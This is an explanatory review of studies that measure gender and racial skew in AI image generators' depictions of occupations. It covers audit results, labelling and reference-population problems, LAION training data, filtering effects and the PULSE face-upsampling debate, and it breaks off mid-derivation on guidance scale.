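Gupta and Brown tested whether newer generations of Stable Diffusion are fairer. They made 8,000 images, 100 for each pairing of 20 occupations and four generations of the model. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled 76% of the people as men. Averaged across occupations, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by about 27 points in the two oldest models, 31 in the next, SDXL, and 20 in the newest, SD 3 Medium. Scientists had one of the most striking gaps, since women are 48% of American scientists but were only 1–18% of those in the images, depending on the model. The improvement in SD 3 Medium was uneven. It produced many more female teachers and social workers than SDXL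 did, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the older models.

More surprisingly, DeepFace labelled 58% of the people as men across ten jobs that women have historically held. Women are 92% of American hair stylists but were only 31% of the ones SDXL drew. If these labels are right, the models mostly drew men despite the stereotype of a female hair stylist, rather than exaggerating it.

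*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and Amazon's Nova Canvas. Each model generated one picture for each of 75 professions, for a total of 965 pictures after a few refusals. A language model labelled each picture by whether it showed a man, and a person who checked 140 of the labels agreed with 96% of them. The table gives the average share of men in each group of 25 professions.

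| Type of profession | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Men in the world workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Mixed | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Female-dominated | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

The images are furthest from the US workforce in the mixed professions, where men are 18 points above their real share. In the female-dominated professions the difference is only about 5 points, which could be chance. Contreras describes that difference as a shortage of men, but the averages show slightly too many. (One profession in this group has a reported gap of −60 points. That can't be a shortage of men, because men are at most 47% of the American workers in any of these professions.)

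Contreras also reports a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in each profession and their share in the pictures, so the models order professions by share of men roughly as the labour market does. The proportions may still differ, because the correlation would be the same if the share of men in the pictures were 20 percentage points too high for every profession.

The models also varied widely around this average. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 96% of the male-dominated professions and 4% of the female-dominated ones. Nova Canvas drew men in 64% and 37.5%, so its pictures were less divided by sex than the real workforce. The study's labour data is one of its weaknesses, because Contreras had four language models look up the share of men in each profession and took the median answer. The figure for any one profession could be several points off.

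*Beyond the Prompt* covers only five professions, but it uses 500 images of each profession from each of six models, and the researchers labelled all 15,000 by hand. None of the 3,000 pictures of nurses showed a man. About 380 would have if the models had matched the American workforce. Five of the models drew surgeons as men 92–100% of the time, while FLUX.1-dev did so 23% of the time. The study cites a British figure that 17% of surgeons are women. Compared with the 83% who are men, five models drew men 9 to 17 percentage points too often and FLUX.1-dev drew them 60 points too rarely.

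### Why the audits disagree about jobs that women dominate

Women were about 42% of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures of historically female jobs, and about 77% in Contreras's. The labour figures can't explain this gap, because women's average share of the real jobs is almost the same in both studies, at 81% and 83%.

The studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. Gupta and Brown ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer, with nothing between the prompt and the model. Contreras used companies' paid services, and suspects that some of the more balanced ones rewrite prompts or filter pictures. Results also vary between model generations. In the historically female jobs, 55% of the people SD 3 Medium drew were women, compared with only about 35% for SDXL.

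The prompts also differed. Gupta and Brown's prompts gave little more than the job title. Contreras had a program write prompts for "stereotypically female-dominated" professions that included details of the setting, tools or task. The program had instructions to avoid gendered words, but a detailed scene can suggest a woman without them.

The labelling may also explain some of the difference. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. *Beyond the Prompt* checked SDXL's nurses by eye and found no men in 500 pictures. Gupta and Brown used smaller images, and some of their prompts asked for a workplace scene, where faces may be harder to read. They also ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it can't find a face.

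Mislabelling probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though. If DeepFace mistook 40% of all women for men, Gupta and Brown should have found about eight errors when they checked 50 images, but they found two. So the two studies' SDXL nurses probably did look different, because of the prompts and settings. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) also found the more familiar stereotype. It had several newer models draw 12 occupations, ten times each, and the librarians and hairdressers were heavily female. Gupta and Brown's claim that image models depict female-dominated jobs as male is therefore doubtful as a general rule, and may be partly wrong even for SDXL.

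Their result for scientists is much less vulnerable to labelling errors. Even if DeepFace had mislabelled 40% of the female scientists, the highest share of women in any of the four models would rise only from 18% to 30%, still 18 points below the real figure.

### Current commercial generators

Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, had Midjourney draw people in 67 occupations without specifying a sex. When the prompt named the job, 82% of the pictures showed men. The study has only one picture per job for each type of prompt, so it can't establish Midjourney's default for any particular job. Still, Midjourney tended to draw women in jobs held mostly by women. It drew them in 11 jobs, including nurse, dental hygienist and flight attendant. The US government publishes the share of women for eight of these, and women are the majority in all of those except newscaster.

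Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 with 25 prompts based on university lecture topics, and two people labelled the 500 resulting pictures. Pictures of one person mostly showed light-skinned men, while pictures of groups were more balanced. About 74% of American computer science undergraduates are men, so a male majority is unsurprising, but the makeup of the field can't explain the difference between single portraits and groups. A user who illustrates a lecture with single portraits will show a higher share of men than one who asks for teams, and an audit that tests only portraits will miss the difference.

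*BAFIS* (2026), by Klassert, Ulges and Fu, is the main evidence that image models don't exaggerate the skew in the workforce. The study compared pictures of 151 occupations from five generators, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev, with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It found no greater skew in the pictures than in the German workforce. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than the German figures show.

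This comparison uses broad sectors, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. A model could draw every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man and still come close to the right proportions for healthcare as a whole. Some of the German prompts used the feminine form of the job title, such as *Buchhalterin* for a female accountant. The paper leaves these prompts out of one of its bias scores but doesn't mention leaving them out of the sector totals. If they were included there, they would raise the share of women.

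Results for doctors also differ between studies. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared two generators with NHS England's figures for 30 medical specialties. Men were 82% of the doctors pictured but 47% of real doctors, and neither generator produced any female general practitioners. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions of anesthesia, pain, and intensive care professionals* reports 68.5% men across 4,400 pictures from four generators, and up to 90% for leadership positions. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, men were 69% of the generated eye doctors, close to their real share of 73% in the United States and 71% in Canada.

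DALL-E 3 gave opposite results in different studies. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala used it through ChatGPT in spring 2024. They chose similar numbers of occupations from five bands, ranging from jobs where over 90% of Finnish workers are women to jobs where under 10% are. A model that matched the Finnish workforce would have drawn women about half the time. DALL-E 3 drew 272 men and 39 women. Ideogram, another generator, drew 138 men and 153 women for the same occupations.

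Hammad and Sowah instead used the programming interface that OpenAI sells to developers, and found more women than men in the results for 28 of 30 prompts. Women were 73% of DALL-E 3's pilots, compared with 5.8% of real pilots, according to an airline pilots' society. In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues also used the interface, and 89% of the mechanics they generated were women, compared with about 2% of real mechanics. But only 61% of the model's nurses were women, compared with about 88% of real nurses, so it didn't overrepresent women in every job.

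In one of Hammad and Sowah's tests, DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting turned "A Doctor" into a South Asian woman in a white coat. Different rewriting, or a change in the service between the tests, could explain the reversal. Either way, "DALL-E 3 is biased against women" and "DALL-E 3 is biased against men" can both be accurate reports of test results. A report on a commercial service therefore needs to state the date and method of access. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 images with three services at two different times, a design that can catch such changes.

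Image models' defaults often don't match the workforce. The most common mismatch is too many men, and it is clearest in jobs with nearly equal numbers of men and women. But there are large exceptions, including some of the best-known products.

### Which reality to compare with

The choice of reference can even reverse the direction of a gap, as Cordero and colleagues' results for DALL-E 3 illustrate.

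| Result | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% of doctors are women | US doctors: 37% women | 15 points too many women |
| 52.5% of doctors are women | NHS England's 30 specialties: 53% women | Almost none |
| 52.5% of doctors are women | Equal split: 50% | 2.5 points too many women, within the margin of error |
| 47% of people across all prompts are white | US population: 60–72% white | 13–25 points too few white people |
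| 47% of people across all prompts are white | World population: about 15% white | 32 points too many white people |

DALL-E 3 over-represents white people compared with the world's workforce but under-represents them compared with the American workforce. The choice of workforce often matters less for gender. In the male-dominated professions Contreras studied, men's share of the images is 12 points above their share of the American workforce and 8.5 points above their share of the world's.

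The measured gap can depend on which workforce figure is used, even within one country. LawNext's *AI video tools depict lawyers and judges as women at far lower rates than real life* (2026) reports that women were 21.6% of the lawyers in Kapwing's test of AI video tools. Kapwing compared this with the American Bar Association's figure of 41.2%, a gap of about −20 points. Using the 46% figure for full-time employed lawyers instead gives a gap of about −24 points.

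The job title itself can be ambiguous, as with Gupta and Brown's "cleaner". American statistics have no such category. They separate janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% women, from maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. Gupta and Brown combined the two into a weighted average of 46%. A model that drew exactly 46% women would match the average, but it would draw 17 points too many women for janitors and 43 points too few for housekeepers. The right comparison depends on whether the pictures show people mopping office corridors or making hotel beds.

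In this case the ambiguity affects the size of the gap but not its direction, which makes the charge against the models much harder to dismiss. Women were 8–20% of the cleaners in Gupta and Brown's images, which is too low even for janitors. The 48% workforce figure for "scientist" combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%), but the models' 1–18% would be too low even if "scientist" meant only physicists.

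Prompts that name no job can also produce results this clear. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts such as "a person" and "someone", and collected 3,200 pictures. DeepFace labelled 96% of the people as white. These prompts have no corresponding workforce to compare with, but 96% is far above the white share of both the American and world populations.

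When the references differ, the intended use of the picture is often the best guide to choosing one. Someone illustrating an article about American surgeons can reasonably expect American proportions. There is less reason to favor one country's workforce when a service has no information about its user. Some services do seem to have such information. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask Meta's image generator for a politician through WhatsApp, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, the pictures contained a Ghanaian flag.

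The language of the prompt can act as a similar clue. Klassert and colleagues found that 68% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's faces looked white with English prompts and 97% with German ones. Part of that shift might be defensible if a German prompt implies a German worker, but many people in Germany aren't white.

An equal split is a different kind of reference because it doesn't describe any real occupation. Hammad and Sowah use it to test for bias, and by that standard over 90% of their results are significantly skewed. But a model that copied the nursing workforce perfectly would fail the same test. (Whether a default that matches the workforce can still be wrong is a separate question.)

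### How labels and wording distort the count

Mislabelling one sex distorts the results most when the other sex is rare. Suppose a model draws only female nurses, and a face-analysis program mistakes 13% of women for men. The program will label 13% of the nurses as men, which is almost exactly the share of American nurses who are men, so the model will appear to match reality. The same error rate for women would hardly matter for a job where nearly all the pictures show men, because there would be few women to mislabel.

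Such errors also tend to affect some groups more than others. Balestrio recounts that a 2018 test of commercial gender classifiers found almost no errors for lighter-skinned men but error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women. If a program like that labels an audit's pictures, it can undercount black women especially, and the tester may blame the image model for the classifier's mistake. Hand labelling avoids this problem but can introduce the labeller's own assumptions. One researcher labelled all 2,800 of Cordero and colleagues' pictures, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed, especially about race.

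Most programs also offer only two gender labels. DeepFace, for example, must label an androgynous person as a man or a woman. Contreras's judge decided only whether each person was a man, so "not a man" includes everyone else, even people whose faces it couldn't read clearly. Entezami and colleagues used separate labels for androgynous people and for people too hard to see. This is better because readers can check whether the result would change if all the uncertain cases went one way.

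Race is harder to label than gender, and some testers measure skin tone instead, but the two aren't interchangeable. In Balestrio's results, DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT Image 1.5's as white. But for the prompt "a person", Gemini's average skin tone was 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, where 10 is the darkest, while GPT Image 1.5's was 3.5. A tester who used skin tone to judge race would wrongly conclude that Gemini drew a more racially mixed group.

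Lighting and make-up also affect measurements of skin tone. Balestrio corrected the colours for lighting but still found that women came out darker than men on average, and thinks blush and warm-toned make-up may be part of the reason. Many East Asian people have light skin, so we can't tell how many people looked white from Entezami and colleagues' finding that most single portraits showed light-skinned people.

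The racial categories may also differ from those in the workforce data. US labour statistics record Hispanic origin separately from race, so their figure for white workers includes many Hispanic people, whereas DeepFace treats "Latino Hispanic" as an alternative to "white". Comparing the two figures for white people would therefore show a gap even if the pictures matched the workforce.

Finally, small changes to a prompt can reverse a result. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99% of 400 pictures for "a human being" but in only 27.5% of 400 for "someone", a difference too large to be due to chance. In *Beyond the Prompt*, 94% of the paramedics drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 were men when the prompt included the word "corporate", compared with 21% when it included "beautiful".

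Rewording a prompt can also change which job it describes. When Kamali and colleagues replaced each job title with a description, the share of men fell from 82% to 66%. This may not show that descriptions weaken the male default, as they suggest, because their description of a doctor, "someone who helps people in hospital", fits a nurse equally well. Similarly, "a person cleaning" could be at home rather than working as a cleaner. Bianchi and colleagues got only feminine-looking faces when they asked Stable Diffusion for "a person cleaning", while men made up 80–92% of the cleaners in Gupta and Brown's study.

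Measuring sensitivity to wording requires many pictures for each version of the prompt. Gupta and Brown report that newer Stable Diffusion models are more sensitive, because the share of men varied more across the five wordings, with an average standard deviation of 13.3 points in the newest model and 9.6 in the oldest. But they had only 20 pictures per wording for each job. With so few, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points when a model draws men and women equally often, and less when the mix is uneven. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from SD 3 Medium drawing a more even mix in some jobs.

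## What the training data contribute

On the data-only view, the male scientists and white faces in a model's output come from its training pictures. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check this, because the pictures aren't public. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on public collections from LAION. But according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), the company described the training data for a 2024 model only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. Most of the evidence linking training pictures to a model's default outputs therefore comes from LAION and from models released in 2022.

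### Why web images are not a census

LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021, built its collections from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. It took the link to each image on those pages and the image's alt text, a short description that web authors write mainly for blind people who use screen readers. For its first large collection, LAION-400M, it then used CLIP, an OpenAI program that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard poorly matched pairs.

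A lawyer therefore gets into the collection only if someone photographs her, puts the picture on a page that Common Crawl saves, and describes it in alt text that scores well. Many lawyers never meet all three conditions. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites research that found alt text for only about half the images on popular, reputable sites.

Taylor and colleagues looked at 1.2 billion LAION images that had English captions and had passed a basic test of visual appeal. About 36% of them came from 25 web domains, mostly online shops, stock photo agencies and web hosts. A stock agency sells pictures of models posing as lawyers, so its photographers have a reason to choose people who look the way customers expect a lawyer to look.

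Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the 2024 re-release of LAION-5B. They could download fewer than half of the images, and those contained 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two face-analysis programs, FairFace and DeepFace, each labelled 50–60% of the faces as white, a little below the white share of the American population but more than three times the world share. FairFace labelled 57–61% of the faces as men, and DeepFace more than 70%, perhaps partly because it mistakes some women for men.

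Both programs also found more women than expected among younger people and more men among older ones, with the change at about age 30 or 40. This could affect images of jobs that people associate with a particular age. For example, a prompt for a judge might produce more men partly because it suggests someone over 50.

Countries with larger economies tend to supply more of the pictures in training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Basu, Bahl and colleagues used a language model to find place names in captions about 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags. Across LAION and two other English-language collections, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that mentioned a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In LAION, the number of pictures from a country correlated at 0.84 with the size of its economy but only 0.26 with its population.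 These figures are about things rather than people, and more than half the captions mentioned no place.

English captions explain some of this. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share rose from 1.8% with LAION's English captions to 26.4% with its Spanish ones. But adding languages doesn't necessarily make the people pictured more varied. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the multilingual part of LAION-5B was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part and had an even higher share of men.

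In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used programs to label nearly 200 million people pictured in that earlier collection. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or mixed, so men were about 55% of those with a clear label. A majority of this size can't explain why Stable Diffusion drew scientists as men at least 82% of the time in Gupta and Brown's test. To explain that, we need to know who appears in the pictures captioned with the word "scientist".

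### How captions mark exceptions

People often mention someone's sex only when it is unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this habit in LAION. Captions indicated the mechanic's sex for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. (First names counted, as well as words such as "female".)

The prompt "a mechanic" doesn't specify a sex. The training captions most like it don't either, and most of them accompany pictures of men. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictured mechanics are women. Captions will indicate the sex of 136 of the women and 240 of the men, which leaves 64 women and 560 men whose captions don't mention it. Women are 20% of all the pictured mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions leave out their sex.

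More generally, if women are a share w of the pictured mechanics, their share among the captions that omit sex is

0.32w / (0.32w + 0.70(1 − w))

If the pictures showed equal numbers of male and female mechanics, women would appear in 31% of those with plain captions. Women would have to be about 69% of the pictured mechanics for the plain captions to be evenly split. So a developer who balanced the pictures but ignored the captions could still end up with a model that mostly draws male mechanics.

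Across the 62 occupations in the study, 59.5% of captions indicated sex. The more women in an occupation's pictures, the less often its captions identified someone as a woman. The correlation is moderate (−0.46), so the effect will be weaker for some jobs than for mechanics.

Captions can teach a model a stereotype even when no one who wrote them thinks badly of women. A photographer who writes "female mechanic" describes the picture accurately and makes it easier to find, but thousands of such captions can together teach a model that a mechanic is a man unless the text indicates otherwise.

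Race may work the same way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions seldom mention that a person is white because people treat whiteness as the norm. If so, captions that say only "lawyer" would mostly describe white lawyers, and captions would mention race mainly for other lawyers. This is plausible, but Seshadri and colleagues measured only sex. Girrbach and colleagues tried to trace racial bias from LAION to models, but their results were inconclusive because too few of the relevant pictures showed people who weren't white.

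### Comparing Stable Diffusion with its training pictures

Seshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion's pictures were more skewed than the pictures it had learned from. They chose 62 occupations, ranging from engineers to dietitians, and used four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of an engineer"
- "A portrait photo of an engineer"
- "A photo of an engineer smiling"
- "A photo of an engineer at work"

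They generated 500 images for each combination of occupation and prompt, or 124,000 for each version of the model. For comparison, they randomly selected 500 LAION images for each occupation from those whose captions contained it. They kept only images from both sets that had a single face that CLIP labeled as a man or a woman with at least 90% probability.

They then calculated amplification for each occupation as

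A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Engineers were 25% women in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. The first figure is 25 points from an even split and the second is 40, so the amplification is 15 points.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to produce images with much more skew than its training data, by an average of 12.57 points. On its own, this would be strong evidence against the view that the problem is only in the data.

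But the random captions weren't much like the prompts. Many contained a name or a word such as "female", and some used the occupation in a different sense. Some captions with the word "president" were about the head of India's cricket board or a basketball team's president of operations, while the model mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

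The researchers first dropped captions that indicated sex, which reduced the average gap in bias between the training data and the generated images to 8.66 points. Among engineers, women were 40% of the people whose captions indicated sex but 10% of the others, and they were also 10% of the engineers in the generated images. Separately, the researchers used a program that measures sentence similarity to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt, and with these captions the gap was 6.76 points. Using both methods together reduced it to 4.35.

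| Training captions used | Average of four prompts | "Photo of the face" prompt | "Portrait photo" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions that don't indicate sex | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

In the study's last experiment, Seshadri and colleagues kept the random captions and changed the prompts instead. They gave the model the training captions word for word and made ten images from each. The average amplification was then only 0.68 points, which answers fairly well the objection that anyone can make a gap disappear by choosing the right part of the data.

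That figure makes the model look better than it is, because most of the captions specified which sex to draw, and the images matched 98% of the time. For captions that didn't indicate sex, the figure was 2.05 points. Some of those captions still contained strong hints, such as a "muscular bearded athlete". Real prompts are usually vaguer, so 2.05 is better read as a minimum.

These results support an important part of the data-only view. A user who types "an engineer" gets 10% women from a model trained on a collection in which 25% of the pictured engineers are women, but most of this apparent amplification arises because the training captions contained much more information than the prompt. When the texts matched, the model reproduced the balance of men and women in its training pictures quite closely.

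Some of the amplification remains unexplained. With both restrictions, it was small enough to be due to chance for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts. The wording clearly mattered in ways that the caption matching didn't capture. For attorneys, the "portrait" prompt produced mostly men and the "at work" prompt produced mostly women. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to turn a prompt into numbers, and OpenAI trained CLIP on a private collection, so any skew that came from CLIP wouldn't show up in a search of LAION.

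The averages also leave out every occupation where the skew changed direction between the training pictures and the output. A job shown mostly with women in the training pictures but mostly with men in the output would be excluded, even though that reversal would be one of the clearest signs that something other than the pictures affected the output.

Girrbach and colleagues tested many more words. For over 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in LAION-400M's pictures with the share in Stable Diffusion's. A straight line through the results accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories. This is good evidence that the data largely determine which categories skew male and which skew female. It doesn't rule out amplification, because the results from a model that doubled every skew would also fall on a straight line.

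### Racist and misogynist material

The skew in LAION's pictures of engineers could arise from ordinary photographs with accurate captions. Other material in the collection was openly degrading.

In September 2021, soon after LAION released LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words into its search page. "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "aunty" all returned pornographic images. Some of their search results showed rape. They suspected that the search program might be favouring such pictures, so they also searched the captions and web addresses directly for sexual terms.

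| Word in the caption | Matching pairs | Pairs with a sexual term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

The percentages are rough, and the pictures Birhane and colleagues saw are stronger evidence than the counts. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which often appear in harmless text, and a simple search for "hot" would also find "photo". LAION's own label marked only 164 of the 11,782 flagged "Desi" pairs as unsafe. The researchers took this to mean the label was unreliable, but their word list may also have caught some innocent pairs.

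*As AI Companies Scale LLM Datasets, They Scale Hate Too* (Mozilla Foundation, 2023) reports that Birhane and other colleagues found disproportionately more hateful text in a larger collection, of two billion pairs, than in LAION-400M. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023, after researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version the next year. The findings from 2021 and 2023 therefore predate LAION's current release, but people trained models on the older versions.

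Some harmful associations involve neither pornography nor slurs. In their 2022 copy of LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Middle Eastern people appeared in them about three times as often as in the whole collection, and black people about one and a half times as often. White people appeared 22% less often. The labels are uncertain, since even two human labellers agreed only moderately about race, but a threefold difference is hard to attribute to mislabelling.

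This material could help explain why a model undresses a woman who asked to appear as an astronaut, or gives a criminal a Middle Eastern face, but it is less likely to explain why a model depicts a lawyer as a man. Cleaning the collection didn't balance it either, since the male and white majorities that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found were in the cleaned version.

### What filters do to the balance

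Removing sexual images from the training data can worsen another skew, the underrepresentation of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post, describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of its training data. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

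OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suspected that its data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter itself might be biased against pictures of women. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two explanations.

However, the averages don't fully explain the results for CEOs, because if "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of the mentions of the two words afterwards. Either the filter removed a much larger share of the images of female executives than these averages suggest, or something else contributed.

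To compensate, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another program to estimate whether a picture came from the full data or the filtered data. A picture with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the full data got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This reduced the changes in both words to about 1%, and the filtered model's output became much more like the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had also drawn more men than women as CEOs, and the reweighting left that skew in place.

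A filter can also favour pictures of women. Schuhmann built a program that scores images for visual appeal, and developers have used it widely to select training pictures. The program learned from the ratings of photographers and AI enthusiasts, and Schuhmann chose its design and the mix of ratings largely by his own taste. Taylor and colleagues found that the captions of images scoring at least 6.5 out of 10 mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. They compare this result to the male gaze in Western painting.

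These extra women may have little effect on the images generated for a prompt such as "a mechanic", because the finding concerns captions that mention women, and the model learns the word "mechanic" mostly from captions that don't. Such a filter could also increase the number of women in the data while making their appearance less varied.

Developers now filter much more heavily. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset that began with 2.9 billion image-caption pairs, mostly from LAION and another web collection, COYO. Its developers kept about 90 million, or 3%. They discarded duplicates, pictures that were small, unattractive, sexual or watermarked, and anything from well-known stock photo sites. They also left out LAION's non-English captions. They then added about 14 million pictures made with other image models, so those models' defaults can enter the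 new data.

In a sample of five million images, Aubin and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of men and women, but mostly European and North American settings. They didn't divide people by occupation, so men and women may still be unevenly represented within particular occupations.

Four programs also wrote new captions for the pictures in MONET. The effect that Seshadri and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not hold for models trained on such captions. A captioning program may write "a man in a dark suit" as readily as "a woman in a dark suit", so being male would no longer be the unstated default. But the program often has to infer from the picture whether someone is a lawyer. If it applies that label more readily to men, the new captions will add a stereotype that the original ones lacked.

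### Whether the fault lies "only" in the data

OpenAI's experiment with GLIDE is some of the best evidence for the data-only view. The two models differed only in the pictures they were trained on, and that changed who appeared as a CEO. But the pictures differed because OpenAI had filtered them, so the data made the CEOs more male as a result of the developer's decision.

LAION decided to use alt text, and Stability AI decided to train on the English part of LAION's collection. Developers who use a public dataset also usually have to assemble their own copy. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the 12.8 billion pairs in DataComp CommonPool, another web collection, come as a table of links and captions, so users must download the pictures from the web themselves.

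Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can check billions of pictures by hand, and that leaving the pornography in would have been worse than filtering it out. Birhane and colleagues describe how the builders of large collections came to prefer crawling the web to selecting images carefully, partly because selection is expensive and they expected size to make up for poor captions.

The size of a dataset is a good excuse for missing individual bad pictures but a weaker one for missing a large, consistent skew, because a sample can reveal it. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found the male majority in LAION-5B using about 0.02% of its links. OpenAI took a few minutes to count words in hundreds of millions of captions.

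## What the model and its settings add to the data

PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred faces, turned a blurred Barack Obama into a white man. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, it also made Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. LeCun blamed the training faces, writing on Twitter in June 2020 that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." Timnit Gebru, who researches fairness in AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

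The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reprinted the exchange. The two positions were closer than they seemed in the quarrel. LeCun soon wrote that he had never meant data was the only cause, and he listed four others: the features a system uses, its architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. He still thought data was the main cause in modern systems, because a network that learns its own features leaves less room for an engineer's assumptions.

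Several researchers doubted that. One of them, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone white if it minimised the average error, but might make more people black if it minimised the median error. A small calculation supports his general point that the same data can produce different results, but it reverses his example. Suppose a program must give every blurred face the same skin tone, from 0 for light to 1 for dark, and 70% of the training faces are 0 and 30% are 1. The tone with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.3. The tone with the lowest absolute error is the median, 0, so everybody comes out light. A program that picked tones at random from the training faces would make 30% of people dark.

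PULSE avoids averaging, because an average of many faces is a blur. It searches the faces that StyleGAN, an existing face generator, can draw until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). Many different faces shrink to the same 16 × 16 pixels, so the blurred picture often isn't enough to identify the person.

After the complaints, Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for the white faces. Changing the region of StyleGAN's possible faces that PULSE searched made no apparent difference. Neither did restarting the search from many random points, in case it was missing suitable faces. The rate at which PULSE found any matching face varied too little to explain what users had seen: 79% for black people, 83% for white people and 90% for Latino people. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, whose faces were 73% white and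 10% black in an earlier analysis they cite.

So LeCun was probably mostly right about PULSE in particular. But the 73% is a share of the faces StyleGAN generates, not of the faces it was trained on, and Menon and colleagues note that generators of this type can underrepresent the rarer kinds of picture in their training data. Their tests ruled out the search procedure as the source of the bias, but couldn't show how much of it came from StyleGAN's training pictures and how much from StyleGAN itself.

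A later comparison, *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), ran PULSE with a generator whose training pictures were half cats. PULSE then appeared to meet all three of the paper's fairness criteria, except when the blurred input was a single pixel. Balancing the data therefore fixed most of the problem, but the search procedure still mattered when the input contained almost no information. The prompt "a lawyer" similarly contains no information about the lawyer's sex.

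Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls the idea that a model merely reflects its dataset "a surprisingly sticky belief". She argues that fixing the data requires knowing in advance which attributes will cause harm. It also requires complete and reliable labels for those attributes, according to the summary of her argument in *Bias in the Machine?*. Developers rarely have either, and even when they have both, a model can infer the attributes from other features that correlate with them. Hooker also points to design choices that affect how accurate a model is for under-represented groups, such as how long training lasts and whether developers use differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in the data. Her examples concern accuracy, so they show that design can matter, but not how much it changes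 the people in generated pictures.

An experiment can show whether something besides the data affects a model's outputs by keeping the training data and the trained model fixed while changing something else, such as a generation setting. If the proportions of men and women in the images change, the data are not the whole cause. A result of no change rules out only the setting that was tested.

### How guidance multiplies a skew

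The guidance scale is the obvious setting to try first, because nearly everyone who uses a diffusion model uses guidance. Without it, pictures often match their prompts only loosely.

Let p(image) be the probability of an image when there is no prompt, and let p(prompt | image) measure how well the prompt fits that image. By Bayes' rule, the learned distribution is

p(image | prompt) ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)

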